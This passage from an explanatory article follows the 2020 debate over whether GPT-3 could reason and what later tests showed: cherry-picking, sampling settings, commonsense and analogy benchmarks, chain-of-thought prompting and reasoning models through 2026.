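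The most extreme version of the playing-dumb theory came from a commenter who told GPT-3 that all blargs are schminky but not all schminkies are blarg. GPT-3 then defined a blarg as a hairy man with a big nose who likes to wear pink underwear, and a schminky as an ugly person with no sense of fashion or hygiene. The commenter took this as a sign of total understanding. Several rerolls then produced nonsense, and the commenter concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but thought it was supposed to act like a dumb human.

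I think that definition fits loosely at best, since a hairy man in pink underwear may be handsome and clean. The bigger problem is that, under the theory, every good answer counts as ability and every bad one as acting. Someone could test the theory by choosing in advance a prompt that should bring out careful answers, then checking whether the share of right answers goes up.

### What would count as reasoning

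Turner asked his critics for the least impressive test that would convince them. One replied that Turner hadn't defined reasoning, even informally, or explained how it differed from interpolating between examples. Turner then offered two partial criteria, which he called woefully incomplete. The first was sensitivity to meaning. When changing a few words in a question greatly changes the answer, a system that reasons should respond correctly to the change and explain it. Turner had varied the bullet question partly for this reason. The second was that the answer should need several steps in sequence, so that nobody could just look it up.

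The critic much preferred the requirement for steps, because sensitivity to meaning shows only that a model handles more than word order, which the critic already suspected GPT-3 did. GPT-3's answers in Turner's interviews don't meet either criterion very well. It changed its answer when gravity lasted longer, but inconsistently, and its explanations were poor. The clearest test of sequential steps was the sum about birthday cakes, which GPT-3 never got right.

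Someone else suggested asking GPT-3 to scramble randomly chosen words, since the scrambled versions were unlikely to be in its training text. This avoids memorisation, but GPT-3 works on tokens, so it has no direct access to the letters it would have to rearrange. Turner had asked for tests that didn't depend on this encoding.

oceaninthemiddleofanisland turned the demand for a definition back on the sceptics. The commenter had once been one of them, and had noticed a habit of dismissing each new success as something pattern matching could do. The remedy was to name a simple problem in advance and commit to changing one's mind if GPT-3 solved it.

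A sceptic proposed a Turing test with competent judges, who would converse by text and try to tell the machine from a human. oceaninthemiddleofanisland called this a sensible evasion, because it leaves the choice of questions to the judges, and anyone can complain afterwards that they should have asked something else. The sceptic answered that people recognised fire long before chemistry could define it, and that committing to a benchmark had misled people before, when they treated chess as a definitive sign of intelligence until Deep Blue beat the world champion. Still, the sceptic named two more tests: playing the game Snake perfectly on unseen maps, and solving new levels of the puzzle game Chronotron in less than ten times the average human playing time. Both tests are precise, but a text predictor could hardly attempt them in July 2020.

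### Selective reporting

skybrian put the worry about cherry-picking into a separate post, *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, named after the discovery that many published findings in psychology and other fields fail when someone repeats the study. GPT-3 works like autocomplete, so players naturally undo, retry and trim its text until they like it. They then share the interesting transcripts and leave the dull ones in the drawer, and readers pass on the most striking of those.

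One commenter argued that bad prompting and sampling were a bigger source of bias than cherry-picking. Cherry-picking, they said, can make a success rate of one in a hundred look like certainty, but bad prompting and sampling can reduce near-certain success to one chance in billions. They added that critics share bad samples even more eagerly than fans share good ones. In particular, they called Kevin Lacker's post *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* wrong, though magazines and blogs had cited it as proof of GPT-3's stupidity.

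The reply's technical example was temperature zero, the setting at which GPT-3 always picks the likeliest next word. Suppose it gives a 60 per cent probability to an opening word that leads to three equally likely wrong answers, and 40 per cent to one that leads only to the right answer. At temperature zero it will be wrong every time. The API also offered ranking, which draws several complete answers and keeps the likeliest. The right answer has a probability of 40 per cent and each wrong one only 20, so ranking twenty draws would almost always return the right one. skybrian responded that adding ranking means testing a different algorithm, so different results should be no surprise, and wanted the discarded answers saved too.

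Turner agreed that posts of highlights give a biased impression, even to readers who know about the bias, because telling them that only 30 per cent of the answers were correct isn't the same as making them read the other 70 per cent. AI Dungeon didn't save the whole tree of edits and rerolls, and he didn't think anyone wanted to publish all the stupid runs. Instead, he noted his rerolls, described the range of answers near any he found impressive, and included some failures.

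Turner also explained that many of his questions about GPT-3 came down to whether it had a "non-negligible chance" of solving new problems that seem to require reasoning. Selective reporting matters less for that question than for a claim about typical performance, because a single success can answer it if luck and copying are unlikely. But he also said he was impressed by how often GPT-3 succeeded, and he needed a count of the failures to support that judgment.

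Others proposed stricter methods. One commenter wanted a precise procedure for getting GPT-3 to judge whether brackets are balanced, so that several people could run it independently and compare its score with chance. Another suggested rewording each prompt several times, because a person would probably continue two versions of Little Red Riding Hood in much the same way, but GPT-3 might not.

### Forecasts

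The argument over the Turing test led to one about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. A commenter objected that by the time an AI could fool competent judges, it would be far too late to start working on alignment. The sceptic hadn't meant that anyone should wait, and the two soon found that they mostly disagreed about words.

The commenter used "fire alarm" to mean an event that makes the public accept strong countermeasures, and expected that there would never be one. They called GPT-3 a "harbinger", meaning only fairly strong evidence that AGI might arrive within the next few years. The sceptic reserved that word for a prototype that clearly showed no more conceptual breakthroughs were needed, and thought GPT-3 didn't stand out enough from earlier successes such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players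 at Go. The sceptic thought AGI was still at least one breakthrough away, but was less sure of this because Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, seemed to disagree. The commenter also thought at least one more breakthrough would probably be necessary.

A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* made the more specific prediction that GPT-3 almost certainly couldn't solve problems that need deep symbolic recursion, which applies a rule repeatedly to its own results. The commenter reasoned that GPT-3 performs a fixed number of matrix multiplications and can't go back to apply the same steps again.

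This is true of a single token, but GPT-3 also takes its earlier output as input, so it can repeat a step if it puts the intermediate results into the text. oceaninthemiddleofanisland had used a similar approach in AI Dungeon to write a program that translates words into Pig Latin. The commenter asked for five possible strategies, had GPT-3 choose one, told it that it had made mistakes, let it list what they might be, and then asked it to try again. The resulting code didn't always work, but it was a lot better than code written in one pass.

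## What later tests and later models showed

OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-3 after Turner's interviews, and some studies described as tests of GPT-3 used one of those. The 2020 model was trained only to predict text, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both from 2022, were also trained to follow instructions. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about the model behind Dragon.

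### The same questions in 2020 and 2022

Gary Marcus, whose list of GPT-2's mistakes had come up in Turner's thread, tested GPT-3 in August 2020 with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They wrote the openings of everyday scenes and let GPT-3 continue them. When one opening had someone add a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drink it, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Of the 157 runs, Marcus and Davis marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, meaning nearly right or far-fetched.

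The totals don't measure how often GPT-3 was right in general, and Marcus and Davis themselves called them "essentially meaningless". They had first tried their scenes on AI Dungeon, dropped the ones it handled reasonably and kept no record of those. Turner's readers had worried about people sharing only GPT-3's best answers, but this selection favored its failures. Marcus and Davis may also have chosen scenes using the wrong model, because GPT-2 probably wrote the replies if they entered each scene as the opening prompt of a custom game.

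In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed and ran them on the then-current version. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. He also put some of Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent against GPT-3's 63. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never decline. Another problem is that sampling is random, so even an unchanged model would probably get some of its old failures right.

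They therefore ran all 80 scenes on text-davinci-002 and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50 per cent, up from 45. They found the new version much less prone to bizarre answers and tangents, but saw only a slight improvement under strict marking. They failed one otherwise good answer for suggesting that a diner with no spoon ask for a fork. The new version also got a sum wrong that the old one had got right. If six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven, but text-davinci-002 gave five.

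However, the two percentages compare different settings. The 2022 runs all used a temperature of 0.7, while about half of the 2020 runs used zero. The other 2020 runs used 0.7 with a frequency penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have already appeared. Counting the marks for the first 22 scenes, on biology and everyday physics, separately by setting gives this:

| Model | Temperature | Runs | Successes | Flawed | Failures |
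|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, August 2020 | 0 | 23 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-3, August 2020 | 0.7 | 22 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| text-davinci-002, June 2022 | 0.7 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 9 |

At temperature 0.7 the newer model did better than the old one, though with so few scenes that could still be luck. The gap between the two settings in 2020 is too large to be luck. In the flour scenes, for example, GPT-3's answer at temperature zero was that you need to move the potatoes to reach the flour. At 0.7 it gave the same answer, then added that someone had stolen the butter. The marking favoured temperature zero a little, because Marcus and Davis didn't count repetition as a mistake. Even so, the commenters who had blamed GPT-3's sampling for some of its nonsense were right about these scenes, although one of them had given temperature zero, the better setting here, as the example of a bad one.

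### New puzzles and a shuffled alphabet

Everyday scenes are a weak test of whether a model is copying, since the web has plenty of text about spilled drinks and missing spoons. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) used a puzzle format invented for the study, the Digit Matrices. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with the last cell empty, and the solver has to work out the rule to fill it. A simple one might have the rows 1 3 5, 2 4 6 and 3 5 blank, where the answer is 7. Harder ones combine up to three rules or use logical operations on sets of digits.

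The model, text-davinci-003, did better on average than 40 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. When it had to write the answer itself, its odds of being right were 1.88 times the students'. If the students were right 60 per cent of the time, for example, the model would be right about 74 per cent of the time. Its advantage was larger when it could choose from a list, though the best student solved every problem. The model and the students tended to struggle with the same kinds of problem, such as those with several different rules, although the correlation was modest (0.39).

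Webb and colleagues also tested analogies between letter strings. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l becomes i j k m. Text-davinci-003 again beat the students overall. But letters in alphabetical order are very common in the training text. Hodel and West, and then Lewis and Mitchell, repeated the test with a scrambled alphabet, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse. These critics concluded that the models' success on other analogies depended on similarity to their training text.

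One of the scrambled alphabets begins x y l k w and later contains the sequence j r q a h v. If x y l k becomes x y l w, because w follows k, then j r q a should become j r q h. A harder version moves the last letter two places, which gives j r q v. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that these problems also require counting along a list, which language models are bad at. They confirmed that GPT-4 did worse than people on such problems, but a version that could write and run code did about as well as the human participants. It used the code only to look up the letters' positions.

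This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule in an unfamiliar alphabet. It is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because the two versions also had different instructions. The researchers told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer. They let the version with code write at any length, and it typically wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Some of the improvement may have come from writing out its reasoning.

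### Writing out the steps

By July 2020, the month of Turner's post, AI Dungeon players on the forum 4chan had found that GPT-3 did better on a problem if they asked it to go through the steps. Alex Reisner told the story in The Atlantic in 2026, in *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. Another early user had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in brackets.

The later research papers listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* include Nye and colleagues' 2021 work on "scratchpads" and two papers from 2022, Wei and colleagues' *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and Kojima and colleagues' *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, while Kojima and colleagues added only the sentence "Let's think step by step", which raised text-davinci-002's score on one set of arithmetic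 word problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. Davis and Marcus also tested text-davinci-002 in 2022, without asking for steps.

Writing out the steps helps partly because it lets the model do more computation in sequence. GPT-3 passes its input through 96 layers in sequence before it scores the next token, which limits how many steps that each depend on the one before can fit into a single pass. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so an answer of 100 tokens allows a chain of up to 9,600 layers. In Turner's problem about birthday cakes, a model that has written "two cakes on 25 birthdays make 50" only has to subtract the stolen cake.

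Models can still do a fair amount without writing out any steps. In a 2026 paper listed in the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, Woodruff and colleagues estimated that the best current models, answering this way, have an even chance of solving problems that take a person about three minutes.

Another possible explanation is that asking for steps makes the text look like a worked solution, and worked solutions on the web are right more often than bare answers. This is close to the 2020 theory that GPT-3 was playing dumb. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different things about the failures in Turner's test. On this one, the model could have given the right answer at once, but the prompt didn't elicit it. On the first, the model couldn't have answered correctly without working through the steps, just as many people can multiply 347 by 286 on paper but not in their heads.

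The blogger nost, in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), thought prompts could make a model look either less or more capable than it was. An unclear prompt could produce bad answers, as GPT-3's defenders had said in 2020, and good answers could owe a lot to the person who kept adjusting the prompt. nost preferred to train a model briefly on the task itself, which directly pushes the model to use whatever it has already learned. BERT-Large, about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well after such training as GPT-3 did from examples in a prompt. nost thought this meant either that GPT-3 could do far more than its prompted scores suggested or that its extra size had added very little.

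### The bullet again

A few years later, a commenter on Turner's thread posted a transcript from Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4. Bing first asked what kind of bullet it was, which Turner had never specified. It then looked up typical speeds, and the commenter chose 1,500 metres per second.

Bing correctly said that the bullet would keep going up forever if gravity lasted only three seconds. But it gave the height as 4,096 metres instead of 4,456, and wrongly said the bullet would continue at its full starting speed. When the commenter hinted that gravity would have slowed the bullet, Bing calculated the correct speed, 1,470.6 metres per second.

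For the case where gravity stops after five minutes, Bing calculated that the bullet would reach its highest point after 153 seconds and land after 306, so it would still be in the air at 300 seconds, at a height of 9,000 metres. All of these figures are correct. Bing then typed 15,000 instead of 1,500 for the starting speed and got a final velocity of −14,400 metres per second instead of −1,440. It concluded that the bullet would keep falling forever, but at the correct speed the bullet would hit the ground about six seconds after gravity stopped.

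Bing got the direction right both times, which GPT-3 had not done reliably. One conversation is a small sample, but Bing's written working makes it more informative than a one-line answer from "Hawking". Readers can see that Bing used the right equations, where it added a zero, and that it did not account for an object falling from 9,000 metres hitting the ground.

### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of the reasoning models, which write out steps without being asked. Developers train them on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and reinforce whatever the model wrote on the way to a correct answer. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy wrote that models trained like this learn, without being shown how, to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches.

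Researchers disagree about what the written steps are. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) collects several experiments in which the text mattered less than one would expect:

- Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that meaningless strings of dots could sometimes do the work of readable steps.
- Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't fall.
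- A 2025 study of leading open models found that 30 to 60 per cent of their steps had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

These results count heavily against reading the steps as a record of how a model reached its answer, but less against the idea that steps supply computation. A dot carries no intermediate result, so dots can give a model room for more parallel work but can't lengthen a chain of dependent steps. And if up to 60 per cent of the steps barely matter, at least 40 per cent matter more.

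Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. If so, the written steps would work like mumbling to jog your memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would, and that anyone can read the chain of thought OpenAI released for one of its proofs. OpenAI released a rewritten summary, however, so it can't settle whether the model reasons or retrieves.

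Models may be starting to do some of their computation outside the text. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays press reports, OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which generally means running the same layers several times before producing a token. This would let a model repeat an operation without writing anything down, which a 2020 commenter had said GPT-3 couldn't do.

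### Unsolved problems and reliability

Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles became complex enough. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would solve the ten-disc puzzle only 36 per cent of the time. A model could therefore know the method and still fail on long puzzles, but the collapse does show that the models couldn't carry the method out reliably.

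Bubeck called the Apple results wrong and told Quanta Magazine that they came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but he offered no new test and suggested that someone revisit the results. Melanie Mitchell, one of the critics who had scrambled the alphabet, found a different weakness in a study where reasoning models solved visual analogy puzzles through superficial shortcuts.

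Research mathematics is a better test of whether models only copy, because nobody can have posted the solution to an open problem. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, in a single attempt. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. But every step follows across its 17 million lines, so it easily meets the demand for precision that Turner's critic made in 2020.

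These results also count against nost's July 2021 forecast that larger language models would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that little would come of them. By that November, nost no longer fully endorsed the post. But the forecast was about making models larger, and reasoning models also rely heavily on a new kind of training, so it may have been less wrong about size alone.

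Famous proofs are selected successes too, so we can't use them to judge how often models get things right. Quanta Magazine also mentions evidence that reasoning models can fail to reason reliably even when they have the right algorithm and enough computation to run it. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that such failures, especially those found in smaller open models, may not occur in the newest commercial ones. Companies keep the workings of their commercial models secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check.

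The models have improved steadily in mathematics and coding, where a program can mark the answers. They have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and even Marcus and Davis wrote in 2025 that a very successful mathematician might keep such a medal on a CV for life. Kambhampati argues that in these subjects a model only has to absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to put together a plausible answer, which a program can then check, and needn't learn a general method of reasoning. If he is right, success in mathematics is weak evidence of how well a model reasons where no program can mark the result. Mitchell worries that people will want to trust the models there too, even though it is hard to trust a model that reaches right answers for the wrong reasons.

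One sceptic had demanded a Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute chats when it was told to play a human character. The judges were students and paid online participants, so the sceptic could still say that they weren't competent enough.
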